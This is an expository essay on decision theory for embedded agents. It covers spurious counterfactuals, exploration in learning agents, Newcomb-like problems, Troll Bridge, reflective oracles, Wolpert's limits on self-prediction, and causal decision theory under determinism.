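The commenter is right that determinism is an empirical question and that other things could have happened if it is false. But these possibilities may not be the ones that a decision needs. Suppose the cosmic ray in the earlier illustration is a true chance event. The agent that habitually takes the five then has a physically possible future in which it takes the ten, but in every such future a ray has damaged it, so the outcome is worth −90. The agent needs to know what would happen if it decided on the ten, in which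 case its chance of taking the ten would be 0.999 instead of 0.001. The expected value of that decision is 9.895, and the agent can't find it by looking at the physically possible futures, because its program returns "five" in all of them.

The commenter's argument works better when the chance is harmless, as it is for the program that chooses *p*. In one of its possible futures, the program takes the ten and gets $10, which is what an agent should consider when it compares the bills. But the program also has to compare values of *p*, and if it runs correctly, it chooses the same value in every physically possible future.

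Another commenter thinks determinism is irrelevant to decision theory, and asks how to build an agent in the Game of Life, a deterministic grid of cells on which one can build a computer. That computer could hold an exact compressed description of its whole world, including itself. This is a good argument that decision theory shouldn't depend on chance, since an agent in that world would still have to choose, but chance could still be useful to agents that have it.

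People on this side of the dispute also argue that engineers can build a computer from chancy parts, with enough redundancy to make errors as rare as they like. The program's output is as much a mathematical fact as it would be on perfect hardware, so indeterminism alone does not remove the five-and-ten problem. Such a computer can never be entirely certain what it will do, but its remaining uncertainty is about hardware failures, which are a poor guide to the consequences of its other options.

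The first commenter also argues that determinism limits what an agent can gain, because an agent with real choices can pick better futures while one without them is stuck with a predetermined payoff. In the illustration, however, the agent in the habit of taking the ten does better than the other agent whether the rays are chancy or merely hard to predict. Chance doesn't favour good outcomes by itself. An agent that wants the $10 needs a program that makes taking the ten likely, and a deterministic world can contain such programs too.

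Another defence of the view that there is no real problem is that logical counterfactuals fail only for an agent in a deterministic world that knows practically everything and cannot set aside what it knows about itself. Real agents know much less, and a designer can always hide some of the agent's knowledge from the part that compares options. Demski and Garrabrant accept that logical omniscience (knowing every logical truth) forces the problem on an agent, but they say that agents without it may have the same problem.

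Hiding knowledge is a more promising idea, and it would work equally well under deterministic and indeterministic physics. Demski agrees, in the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, that an agent which ignored its own source code and thought only about its environment would have no trouble with the two bills. Another commenter, Ian Televan, says people seem to do something like this. When they imagine taking the worse option, they are "selectively blind" to the fact that they would never take it. Demski thinks many people share this intuition, but that it is hard to say exactly what an agent should be blind to. For instance, one of the twins has to forget which bill it will take but remember that the other twin will take the same one.

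## Does acting at random teach an agent the right counterfactuals?

An agent could try each action and see what happens, instead of working out what to ignore. Programs that learn from rewards often use epsilon-exploration. With a small probability ε, the agent takes an action at random. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated payoff. Either way, it updates its estimate for that action using the payoff it receives.

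Suppose an agent chooses between the two bills every day, with ε = 0.02, and starts out believing that the ten pays nothing. Half of its random choices are the ten, so it takes the ten about once every 100 days. Once it has seen the ten pay $10 a few times, it takes the ten every day except about one in 100, when it explores and takes the five. From then on, exploring costs it five cents a day on average.

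According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that explores can eventually learn realistic counterfactuals if it plays similar games often enough and cannot predict when it will explore. If it knew that it was not exploring today, it could treat such days as a separate case and ignore what it had learned from exploring. It could also work out which bill it was going to take, which would make the spurious proofs possible again. To prevent this, Demski and Garrabrant suggest a version of the chicken rule that uses probabilities instead of proofs, so that an agent that becomes too sure of its action takes a different one.

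### Does the exploration have to be random?

Exploration only needs to look random to the agent. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives an example that uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves them over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced this program, which works like a market where many simple programs, called traders, bet on the statements.

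Garrabrant's agent uses this market to estimate what each bill pays, and takes the one with the higher estimate. Without exploration, a single rich trader can make it take the five forever. The trader bets that the ten will pay nothing if the agent takes it. The agent then takes the five, so the market cancels the bet and returns the money, and the trader can make the same bet in the next round.

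If the agent explores, it sometimes takes the ten and the trader loses money. Garrabrant's agent ends up taking the ten in all but a fraction ε of the rounds. It picks the exploratory rounds pseudo-randomly, so a deterministic computation could produce all of its choices. Pseudo-random exploration works as long as no trader can do that computation in time. If a trader could, it would make its misleading bet only in ordinary rounds and never lose.

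A commenter asks whether it would be enough for the market to give each action a probability of at least ε, without the agent ever exploring. Another replies that the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten sometimes. So this agent has to explore, unlike the one in Gurkenglas's proposal, but its choice can still be physically determined.

Deterministic sequences can also replace chance in the payoffs. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between a known amount and a bet that pays 1 or 0 depending on a remote binary digit of pi. If the agent lacks the computing power to predict these digits better than chance, it learns to value the bet at 1/2, as it would a bet on a fair coin toss.

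### A trial on oneself

Researchers test a drug by assigning it to patients at random, because patients who choose to take it may differ in other ways from those who don't. The forum post *Musings on Exploration* (2018) treats exploration as the same kind of trial, run by the agent on its own actions. Randomness breaks the link between an action and whatever usually leads the agent to take it.

Suppose the agent used to take the $10 bill only when a damaging cosmic ray struck, but now sometimes chooses at random. It groups these random choices by which bill the random number selected. Rays are equally common in both groups, so the damage no longer makes the $10 bill look worse, and the agent estimates that taking it is worth almost $5 more than taking the $5 bill.

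Such a trial measures what an action changes when everything before it stays the same. People disagree about whether this is the right thing to measure in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent plays many times against a predictor that knows its habits but can't foresee when it will explore. As long as the agent's habit is to take one box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. When exploration makes the agent take both boxes, it gets $1,001,000, so it makes taking both its habit. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty. The agent now gets $1,000 for taking both boxes and nothing when exploration makes it take only the opaque one, so it never changes back.

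| | Exploring with one box | Exploring with both boxes | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of one box, exploration unforeseen | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Take both |
| Habit of both boxes, exploration unforeseen | $0 | $1,000 | Take both |
| Either habit, exploration foreseen | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Take one |

In the first two rows, the agent learns that taking both boxes adds $1,000. CDT uses this counterfactual, and a causal decision theorist would say that the agent has learned the truth. Someone who favours taking one box would point out that the agent used to earn about $1,000,000 a round and now earns about $1,000. Further exploration can't settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree about what each exploratory choice pays.

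Garrabrant describes a similar game for the agent with the logical inductor. The agent gets a small reward for taking the ten, and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the five. If the predictor knows only as much as the agent does, the agent learns from exploration to take the ten and misses the larger reward. If the predictor can foresee exploration, the agent learns to take the five, as in the last row of the table. The agent could use the same pseudo-random generator in all three rows, and what it learns depends on whether the predictor can compute the generator's output. With a quantum source that nobody can predict, it would always learn to take both boxes.

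### Actions and habits

A surprising action may have different results from the same action done habitually. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they thought they could get away with it, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the agent's source code. A theft during exploration may well benefit the agent, because the interviewer may not foresee it, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. But if the agent concludes that stealing is worthwhile and makes a habit of it, the interviewer will see that it can't be trusted.

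Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give a more practical example in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). In a trial, a self-driving car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which it has picked. Journeys take longer on the careful days, but the drop in accidents presumably justifies this, so the manufacturer makes all its cars drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, and start cutting them off. Journeys become much longer than on the careful days of the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial correctly measured the effect of driving carefully for a day, but the manufacturer needed to know the effect of always driving carefully.

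### Learning agents in Newcomb-like problems

Bell and colleagues study this difference mathematically. In their model, the agent learns a value for each action, and the payoff can depend on both the action it takes and its policy, which is the probability it gives to each action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with probability *p*, which is also the agent's probability of taking one box, and the other box holds 5. Taking one box is worth 10*p* on average, and taking both is worth 10*p* + 5. Taking both is better by 5 whatever *p* is, but the agent's average payoff is 5 + 5*p*, which is highest if it always takes one box.

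They prove that if such an agent keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes is the best one available given how the environment responds to that policy. The only ratifiable policy here is to always take both boxes, so the agent can't settle on taking one box, which earns 10, and may settle on taking both, which earns 5. This is partly because the agent keeps exploring. An agent that stops exploring can keep taking one box, because it no longer sees what taking both would earn.

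Some agents never settle on a policy. In one experiment, Bell and colleagues had an agent with ε = 0.01 play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copied its probabilities, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. The agent kept switching its favourite move, at longer and longer intervals. The theorem about ratifiable policies does not require physical randomness. Bell and colleagues assume only that the environment can predict the agent's probabilities but not its individual actions, and they note that an AI can meet this condition with pseudo-random choices even if others know its source code.

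The outcome changes if the agent can't act unpredictably. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem is then an ordinary learning problem, in which standard methods can find the action with the highest average payoff. This may be why an earlier experiment came out differently. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a standard learner with ε = 0.1 learned the choice with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem.

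An agent can also learn values for whole policies. It could take one box 90% of the time for a month, then 10% of the time for a month, and compare its average payoffs. If the predictor adjusts to each policy, the agent will find that taking one box more often pays better. Bell and colleagues report that earlier work usually finds that such learners reach the policy EDT favours among those they consider.

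Oesterheld and colleagues take another approach, in which the agent never estimates the payoff an untaken action would have had. The agent has hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a payoff. In every round, each hypothesis bids the payoff it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual payoff. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their money, but a small allowance lets them bid again later, so the agent keeps testing them.

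They prove that if an option reliably pays at least a certain amount, and the agent can identify that option, the agent's average payoff will eventually be at least that high. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is always right, taking one box always pays $1,000,000, so the agent learns to take one box. But the predictor has to be right about the agent's tests too. If it could foresee only the agent's habits, taking one box would sometimes pay nothing, and the theorem would no longer guarantee an average of $1,000,000.

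Oesterheld and colleagues doubt that a rational agent should have to randomise. Learning agents are commonly judged by their regret, which is how much more the best single option would have earned than the agent did. Agents with private random numbers can keep their regret low. But in one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability *p* gets 1/4 + *p*/2 for taking one box and *p*/4 more for taking both, so its regret is *p*²/4. An agent that always takes both boxes earns 1/4 and has no regret, while one that always takes one box earns 3/4 and has the most regret. This is a good reason not to judge agents by regret when the payoffs depend on their policies.

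The most recent experiments also compare whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that can consider several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Over 1,000 episodes, it took one box if the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both if it was below, which is the optimal strategy. However, they had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the result doesn't show that it could learn from experience how the predictor responds.

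### Troll Bridge

Exploration can also mislead an agent when nobody predicts its choices. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent gets 1 for crossing a bridge and 0.5 for staying where it is. But if the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

In the first version, the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing pays 1, and the bad reason is that its logic is inconsistent. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". An argument that Sam Eisenstat worked out then goes as follows:

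1. Suppose X has a proof, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent must have proved that crossing pays 1.
3. Its logic has now proved two different payoffs for crossing, which implies that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent does cross, and its logic can prove this by going through the program. So its logic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
5. So if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.
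6. The agent stays where it is.

Staying may be reasonable for this agent, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, but its certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong. An agent that weighs probabilities ought to be able to take a small risk. However, a similar argument applies to an agent that uses the probabilistic chicken rule, if the troll punishes crossings caused by that rule. The agent becomes certain that crossing would blow up the bridge, so it stays, even if being blown up is only a millionth worse than staying.

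An agent that explores to learn whether the bridge is safe can be misled. In the next version, the troll also counts exploration as a bad reason to cross, so it blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because it is exploring. Suppose the agent proves that crossing will yield 0 in a certain round. It then prefers to stay, so it will cross only if it explores, in which case the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does yield 0. A proof that crossing yields 0 would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. An agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for years before finding this proof, and then stop. After that it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up every time.

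The trial fails here because the random number affects the payoff directly, as well as through the agent's choice. Physical randomness wouldn't help, since the troll can look at the number once the agent is on the bridge and so doesn't need to predict it.

*Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair because it targets the ability to run randomised trials, which an agent needs to learn what causes what, and argues that one can design a similar troll for almost any method of exploring. This is a fair defence of exploration as a way of learning. But ordinary learners that don't reason about their own programs can get past the troll if they start out optimistic enough, because they then cross by choice and see that it is safe, whereas the Löb argument stops an agent however optimistic it is.

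However, the argument may not apply to every agent that reasons logically. Demski had said that it would also stop an agent with a logical inductor from crossing, but *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) calls this proof "rather sketchy" and describes a variant that might cross. The variant limits how many bets each trader can make, so the agent may not fully believe a statement even after finding a proof of it. If so, the agent may still cross by choice after proving that crossing yields 0, and the Löb argument fails. This solution is uncomfortable because the agent makes a better decision by trusting its proofs less.

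### Actions that an agent can't undo

An agent that learns by exploring must also survive its experiments. *Musings on Exploration* points out that an agent that never stops exploring is certain to meet with catastrophe if some of its actions are irreversible, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward when close to the ground. The post recommends exploring only when the agent expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring, and doesn't expect a trap.

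Aryal and colleagues tested agents on a choice between two levers. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the better lever also occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for a cautious agent that prepared for the worst case. A Bayesian agent with the same wrong belief but a more exploratory strategy had a rate of 64.5%. When 99% of worlds were safe, the cautious agent did worse, with a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew how rare risky worlds were.

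A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* argues that whether something counts as a trap depends on how the agent describes its uncertainty. Suppose one action leads to heaven with probability 70% and otherwise to hell, and another leads to each with probability 50%. If the outcome is truly random, the first action is just the better gamble. If the outcome is already settled but the agent doesn't know it, the first action is a trap in some of the worlds the agent might be in. The agent should choose the first action in either case. The commenter applies this to quantum physics: if a deterministic theory underlies quantum theory, a strategy that looks optimal to an agent that knows only quantum theory might look suicidal to one that knows the deeper theory.

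## Does randomness let an agent predict itself without contradiction?

Exploration and the chicken rule both keep an agent from being sure what it will do. But an agent among other agents can benefit from knowing what it will do, because the others act on what they expect of it. Suppose the delivery robot can ask a perfect forecaster which road it will take, and its engineers have told it to take whichever road the forecaster doesn't name. If the forecaster answers "left", the robot goes right, and if the forecaster answers "right", the robot goes left, so neither answer is correct.

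This doesn't make the robot's choice physically open. The forecaster may know exactly how the robot would react to each answer, and a second observer who kept quiet could predict both the answer and the road. The contradiction arises because the forecast influences the choice it is about, and it arises for only one of the four ways a robot can react to such a forecast:

| The robot's rule | Correct forecasts |
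|---|---|
| Go left whatever the forecast | "Left" |
| Go right whatever the forecast | "Right" |
| Do what the forecast says | "Left" and "right" |
| Do the opposite | None |

A correct forecast is a fixed point of the robot's reaction, meaning that hearing the forecast leads the robot to behave as forecast. Probabilities allow more fixed points. Suppose the forecaster announces a probability *p* that the robot will go left, and the robot then tosses a weighted coin and goes left with probability 1 − *p*. The forecast *p* = 0.5 is then correct. Any continuous reaction to a probability has a fixed point, but an agent designed to be contrary can easily react discontinuously. For example, a robot that goes right for certain if *p* is at least 0.5, and left for certain otherwise, has no fixed point. The LessWrong post *Fixed points and free will* notes that fixed points may be missing when the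 reaction isn't continuous, though it calls continuity plausible in some real-world settings.

### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this by making some of the forecaster's answers random. Their forecaster is an oracle that answers questions about programs, which can themselves toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question names a program M and a probability *p*, and asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than *p*. For programs that are sure to halt and return 0 or 1, the rules are:

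- If M returns 1 with a probability above *p*, the oracle answers 1, for "yes".
- If M returns 1 with a probability below *p*, the oracle answers 0, for "no".
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random with any odds.

An oracle that satisfies these rules for every such program is called reflective. Its random answers are independent of each other, even when a program repeats a query.

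The contrary agent is now a program that asks whether it will return 1 with a probability above one half, and returns the opposite of the answer:

`M() = 1 − O(M, 0.5)`

Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so M returns 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

1. If 1 − *q* were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. Then *q* would be 1, and M would never return 1.
2. If 1 − *q* were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time. Then *q* would be 0, and M would always return 1.
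3. Both cases contradict themselves, so 1 − *q* is exactly 0.5, and the oracle answers 1 half the time.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that every reflective oracle must treat this program the same way. Changing the program's question doesn't create a contradiction. If M asks about 0.7 instead, the oracle answers 1 in 30% of cases and M returns 1 in 70%. If M asks about 0.5 twice and returns 0 only when both answers are 1, the oracle answers 1 about 71% of the time, and M still returns 1 half the time.

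The agent learns its odds this way, but not what it is about to do. As a forecast of a particular run, the oracle's answer is always wrong. For example, when the oracle answers 1, M's probability of returning 1 is indeed at least one half, but M then returns 0.

Programs can ask about each other in circles, so it takes a proof to show that an oracle can obey the rules for every program at once. Fallenstein and colleagues in effect consider a table that lists the probability of a "yes" to every question and the probability that each program returns 1. They revise a table by using its probabilities for the programs to work out which answers the rules allow, and its probabilities for the answers to work out how the programs would behave. A table that is one of its own allowed revisions describes a reflective oracle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists, provided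 that the allowed revisions leave no gaps. Meeting this condition requires random answers. Without them, the probability of a "yes" would jump from 0 to 1 as M's probability of returning 1 passed 0.5, and the only consistent solution for the contrary agent requires a probability between 0 and 1.

The proof doesn't show how to find the oracle. However, Wyeth and colleagues explain that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning an ordinary computer can approximate them ever more closely but can't calculate how close the approximation is.

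### Games between programs

Two ordinary players can produce the same contradiction. In matching pennies, the first player wins if the two choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code and can predict each other perfectly. If the first picks heads, the second predicts this and picks tails, but then the first would have predicted that and picked tails too. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. Fallenstein and colleagues add that a halting oracle wouldn't help, because a program that uses one can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that use one.

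Game theorists deal with this by letting players randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players pick heads half the time. But this approach treats the players as special objects that can randomise and are listed separately from the rest of the world, whereas an embedded agent has to find the other players in its environment.

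A reflective oracle lets ordinary programs reach the same equilibrium. Suppose an agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, and values outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *u*(0) and *u*(1) be the expected values of the two actions. The agent writes down a program E that returns 1 with probability

`(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2`

The probability that E returns 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. Without running E, the agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, then takes action 1 if the answer is 1 and action 0 if it is 0. The oracle can answer at random only if the two actions are equally good, so the randomness never makes the agent choose a worse action.

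In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads. The first player's E returns 1 with the probability that the second picks heads, and the second player's E returns 1 with the probability that the first picks tails. If the second player favoured heads even slightly, the first would always pick heads, and the second would then always pick tails. The only consistent solution is for both to pick heads half the time.

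Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this works in general. The agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle satisfies its rules for the questions the agents ask, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the shared oracle determines which one the agents play.

This lets an agent model a world containing agents as powerful as itself. AIXI can't do this, because none of the computable environments it considers could contain another AIXI.

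Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve a related puzzle, the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's work in game theory made well known. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who are unsure which members of the class the others are using. If the class leaves out those best strategies, a player may assign zero probability to what the others are actually doing, and so never learn it. With a reflective oracle, the class can include both every computable strategy and these best responses. Wyeth and colleagues also describe agents that don't know the game they are playing and that each act on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its probability. In any computable game, the probability that each of these agents is playing within a given margin of its best response approaches 1.

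### The oracle doesn't supply the counterfactual

To calculate *u*(0) and *u*(1), the agent needs a value for the action it won't take. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent has a model that maps each action to its consequences. The model has to match the real world for the action the agent takes. For the other action, they suggest simulating what would happen if something replaced the output signal of the agent's decision-making component.

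With the two bills, let action 1 be taking the ten, and value $10 at 1 and $5 at 0.5. If the model is right about both bills, E returns 1 with probability 0.75, so the agent takes the ten. If the model is right about the five but predicts that taking the ten yields nothing, E returns 1 with probability 0.25, so the agent takes the five. The model still matches the real world for the action taken, and the oracle has answered correctly without any randomness. So the oracle doesn't protect the agent from a spurious counterfactual. To do that, the designer has to find the agent's decision in the world and specify what replacing it would change.

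Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles, but their agents treat their own actions as evidence, as in EDT. The difference shows in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. An agent of the kind Fallenstein and colleagues describe holds its twin's choice fixed. If the twin cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 3*q* + 1, so the agent defects. An agent that expects its twin to do whatever it does compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Both kinds of agent predict themselves and their twins consistently, so consistency alone doesn't show which kind is reasoning correctly.

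The agents described by Meulemans and colleagues treat their own choices as evidence about the choices of others from the start, without being told that the others are similar to them. They do this because they initially give more weight to universes with short descriptions, and two similar agents take less text to describe than two unrelated ones. Under the grain of truth condition, such agents come to play strategies that are approximately best by their own beliefs, including their beliefs about how similar the others are. This guarantee is limited because experience corrects an agent's beliefs about what actually happens, but its beliefs about actions it never takes may remain wrong.

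### Learning to predict one's own actions

Without a reflective oracle, an agent that predicts itself can have difficulty learning even a very simple world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence. Joint AIXI gives every possible action some probability, so it never divides zero by zero as an EDT agent might. But when it considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted that action. An action can therefore look bad because of the kind of world in which the agent would take it, as with the damaging cosmic ray.

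Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so it may be that none of them describes its behaviour correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask how well it would learn if an adversary picked its actions. In their example, the world repeats each action back to the agent as its next percept. A person would notice this within a few rounds, but for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the whole series of correct percepts falls towards zero. For ordinary AIXI, which takes its actions as given, this probability stays above a fixed positive number.

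The predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers never produce another symbol. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives a better result for deterministic environments. The predictor then eventually learns any such environment, whatever actions the adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter leave the stochastic case open and doubt that the result extends to it, so determinism, the supposed source of the trouble, makes learning easier to prove here.

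The negative result may not matter in practice, because the action sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable and joint AIXI may never produce one. A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle avoids the difficulty, because its own behaviour is among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embeddedness, although the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

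### Does the randomness have to be physical?

The rules for a reflective oracle specify probabilities, but not where they come from. Suppose the oracle takes its random answers from a list of coin tosses recorded yesterday and sealed in an envelope. The answer to each question is now physically determined. But if no program can find out what is on the list, the contrary agent's best prediction is still that it will return 1 with probability one half.

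If the agent can read the list, the contradiction returns. It then knows which answer it will get and what it will return, so its probability of returning 1 is 0 or 1, and any correct answer would be one it contradicts. A quantum source would prevent this if nobody could know its results in advance. But the agent only needs the answers to be unpredictable to it, so sealing the list securely in an envelope would also work. Physical chance elsewhere in the world doesn't help, since a contrary robot can defeat every definite forecast it hears whether or not its world is deterministic.

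### Limits that hold under any physics

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay makes a similar argument about people, using the example of someone about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast. If the brain is deterministic, an observer with complete information and unlimited computing power could predict the choice, as long as the observer kept quiet. But showing the person the prediction could make it wrong, because reading it would change the brain state it was based on. Revising the prediction to allow for this change would alter its effect on the brain, which would require another revision, and so on without end. MacKay, who credits the basic point to Karl Popper, says it holds whether or not the brain is deterministic.

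MacKay develops the idea in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970). Anyone who accepts the theory and data behind an eclipse prediction is logically committed to accepting the prediction. MacKay denies that a person is always committed in this way to accepting a prediction of their own choice, even if onlookers would be right to believe it.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) rejects MacKay's claim that a prediction can't allow for the effect of hearing it, arguing that adaptive control in engineering refutes it. The table of the robot's four rules supports Wolpert. If a person would choose porridge whatever anyone predicted, the observer can say "porridge" and be right, so the regress ends. MacKay would reply that the person still has the power to defy the prediction, but even if the person has that power, the prediction isn't false. MacKay's argument is strongest for a person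 determined to do the opposite of what is predicted.

Wolpert proves limits on anything that observes, predicts or remembers. He describes each device by its setup and its conclusion, which is "yes" or "no". A device can infer another device's conclusion if one setup guarantees a correct answer to "Will it conclude yes?" and a second setup guarantees a correct answer to "Will it conclude no?" No device can infer its own conclusion, because either answer it gave to "Will it conclude no?" would be wrong.

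Two devices can't infer each other either, if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose the first is set up to answer whether the second will conclude "yes", and the second to answer whether the first will conclude "no". They can't both be correct, because the first would have to agree with the second while the second disagreed with the first. Matching pennies has the same conflict. Wolpert also defines a stronger kind of inference, in which one device can work out what another would conclude from any setup. No two devices can do this to each other, even if their setups are not independent. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) also includes this result.

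These proofs don't depend on the laws of physics or on how powerful the devices are, so they also apply to oracles. Wolpert notes that a device may fail even if its program contains the correct answer. Chance allows trade-offs in mutual inference but doesn't remove the limit on it. Suppose two devices each have two equally likely setups, chosen independently, and accuracy is measured on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss. The product of their accuracies in inferring each other is at most 1/4. For example, both can reach 1/2 if each answers one of its two questions perfectly and the other at random.

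Wolpert leaves aside devices that infer the probability of an event instead of whether it happens. A reflective oracle answers questions about probabilities, so it doesn't conflict with his theorems. In matching pennies, both players can know that the other will pick heads half the time, but they can't both reliably know which side the other will pick.

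## Does causal decision theory get into trouble only if the laws are deterministic?

Wolpert's limits hold under any laws of nature, but causal decision theory (CDT) has a problem that seems to arise only if the laws are deterministic. Under determinism, if an agent had acted differently, either the past or the laws would have been different. An agent using CDT therefore can't hold both fixed when evaluating an act it won't perform, and philosophers have designed bets that exploit this.

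### Would the past have been different, or the laws?

Suppose determinism is true and someone did not blink a moment ago. To work out what the world would have been like if she had, most causal decision theorists use an answer the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1979. In the most similar world where she blinks, everything matches our world until just before the blink. Then a small "miracle" occurs, such as the firing of one neuron that did not fire in our world, and after that everything follows our laws again. The miracle violates our laws but not the laws of that world, which are slightly different. Lewis's answer therefore implies that if she had blinked, the laws would have been different.

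Cian Dorr thinks the past would have been different instead. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* describes the most similar world, on this view, as one that obeys our laws perfectly and matches our history on a large scale, but not in microscopic detail. It sounds odd to say that the early universe would have been different if she had blinked. According to Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), Dorr replies that the differences are tiny and concern things like the exact arrangement of atoms, which few people try to discover. Many people spend their lives trying to discover the laws, so keeping the laws fixed matters more.

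Daniel Nolan would keep both the past and the laws fixed by allowing impossible worlds. In the nearest world where she blinks, both are the same as here and she blinks anyway, which is a contradiction. Williamson and Sandgren adopt this idea for CDT but require such a world to contain as few other impossibilities as it can. Without some such condition, anything might be true there. Wolfgang Schwarz explored a similar proposal in the essay *Decision-making under determinism* but was uneasy about it because it is unclear how an agent should value a contradictory outcome. Williamson and Sandgren value an impossible world by the ordinary outcomes it contains, such as winning a dollar.

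Chancy laws make all three answers unnecessary. If the past and the laws leave the blink to chance, a world where she blinks can have the same past and laws as ours. But chance often also affects what happens after the act. Suppose the delivery robot went left, and there was a 30% chance that a landslide would have delayed it on the right-hand road. If it had gone right, it might have arrived early or late, so neither "it would have arrived early" nor "it would have arrived late" is true.

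This is a problem for the simplest form of CDT, which weights each outcome by the agent's confidence that the act would lead to it. Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that this formula fails if there is no particular outcome that the act would lead to. Lewis's version instead uses the chance each outcome would have if the agent performed the act. If going right would give the robot a 0.7 chance of arriving early, and arriving early is worth 10 and arriving late is worth nothing, then going right is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The agent can therefore compare its options even when there is no fact about which outcome would have happened.

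The agent also has to know which chance events to hold fixed. Kment adapts an example from Edgington in which someone turns down ticket 17 in a lottery, and a chancy draw then picks 17. It seems that she would have won if she had bought it. But if the company had used a different machine for the draw, 17 might not have come up. Kment's explanation is that buying a ticket has no effect on the draw, whereas the choice of machine is one of its causes. So an agent still needs to know what causes what, even if the laws are chancy.

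### A bet on the past

The best-known bet of this kind comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P and insists that she take one. According to P, the state of the world on a certain day in the distant past, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
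| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie is certain that determinism is true, so she knows in advance how each bet would turn out. If she takes Bet 2, the past must have determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1.

CDT nevertheless recommends Bet 1. Nothing Suzie does now can affect the distant past, so CDT gives P the same probability *p* for both bets. Bet 1 is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1 dollars, and Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10, so Bet 1 is $9 better whatever *p* is. A bookmaker could offer the same bets to a follower of CDT every day and collect a dollar each time.

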